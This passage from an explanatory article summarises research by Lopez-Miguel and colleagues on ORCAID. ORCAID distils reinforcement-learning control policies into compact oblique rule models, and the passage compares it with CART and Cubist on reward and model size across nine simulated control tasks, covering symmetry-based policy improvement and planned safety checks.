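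For the mountain car, which has to build up speed to climb a hill, two rules performed as well as the original policy. In some regions the acceleration is 0.8 times the position plus 0.4. Everywhere else, it is 0.6 times the position minus 0.5 times the velocity minus 0.9.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues compared ORCAID with CART trees and with Cubist, which combines single-feature conditions with linear models. The table gives each copy's reward relative to the original policy (100% means equal performance), then its size, which is mainly the number of nonzero weights and conditions.

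| Task | ORCAID | CART | Cubist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 98%, 24 | 99%, 185 | 97%, 49 |
| Pendulum | 92%, 59 | 93%, 1,625 | 95%, 250 |
| Lunar lander | 90%, 316 | 39%, 4,099 | 88%, 1,161 |
| Inverted pendulum | 84%, 19 | 85%, 848 | 82%, 27 |
| Inverted double pendulum | 103%, 146 | 5%, 4,147 | 69%, 1,595 |
| Reacher (robot arm) | 80%, 457 | 56%, 3,328 | 81%, 4,820 |
| Swimmer | 90%, 62 | 95%, 2,384 | 101%, 2,761 |
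| Hopper | 89%, 720 | 17%, 4,238 | 86%, 850 |
| Half cheetah | 78%, 3,215 | 47%, 6,032 | 85%, 7,500 |

The averages are 89% for ORCAID, 87% for Cubist and 60% for CART. Since Cubist also uses single-feature conditions, most of CART's deficit probably comes from its constant leaves. The main benefit of oblique splits here is smaller models. The size measure exaggerates that benefit somewhat, because it counts a CART test again for every leaf below it, and because Cubist needs a separate model for each action. But ORCAID's models are also smaller than Cubist's on the four tasks with a single action, where Cubist needs only one model.

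Copying individual actions closely doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because small errors build up. On the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the mean squared error of the actions was 0.051 for ORCAID and 0.056 for CART, yet ORCAID kept 89% of the reward and CART only 17%.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also used the rules to improve the original policies. Many control tasks are symmetrical, so a rule for a joint bending one way should have a counterpart for the other way. A program mirrored randomly chosen rules, let them override the policy in the mirrored situations, and tested whether the return rose. On the lunar lander, the best improvement was 8.2% with ORCAID's rules and 4.9% with CART's. On the inverted pendulum, the best was 18% with ORCAID's and 24% with Cubist's, so single-feature rules can improve a policy at least as much as ORCAID's.

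The researchers found improvements by automatic search, but the rules helped them interpret the results. For the swimmer, a jointed body that moves through fluid, they used a model with only one test, which separated states that looked like the power stroke from those that looked like the recovery stroke. Mirroring the power-stroke rule improved the policy, suggesting that the policy had not fully learned the symmetry during training. They propose enforcing the mirrored rule or retraining the policy with examples of it.

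The evidence that people can read these models is weaker, because the researchers asked six language models to judge interpretability and left human studies for later. They also plan to check safety requirements by combining the rules with models of the environment. A safety proof would apply only to the copy, so an engineer would have to use the copy instead of the original policy to benefit from it.

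The largest task, the half cheetah, has 17 measurements and six actions. Its ORCAID model has a size of 3,215 and the lowest relative reward of the nine. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues expect that larger tasks may require reducing the number of features first.
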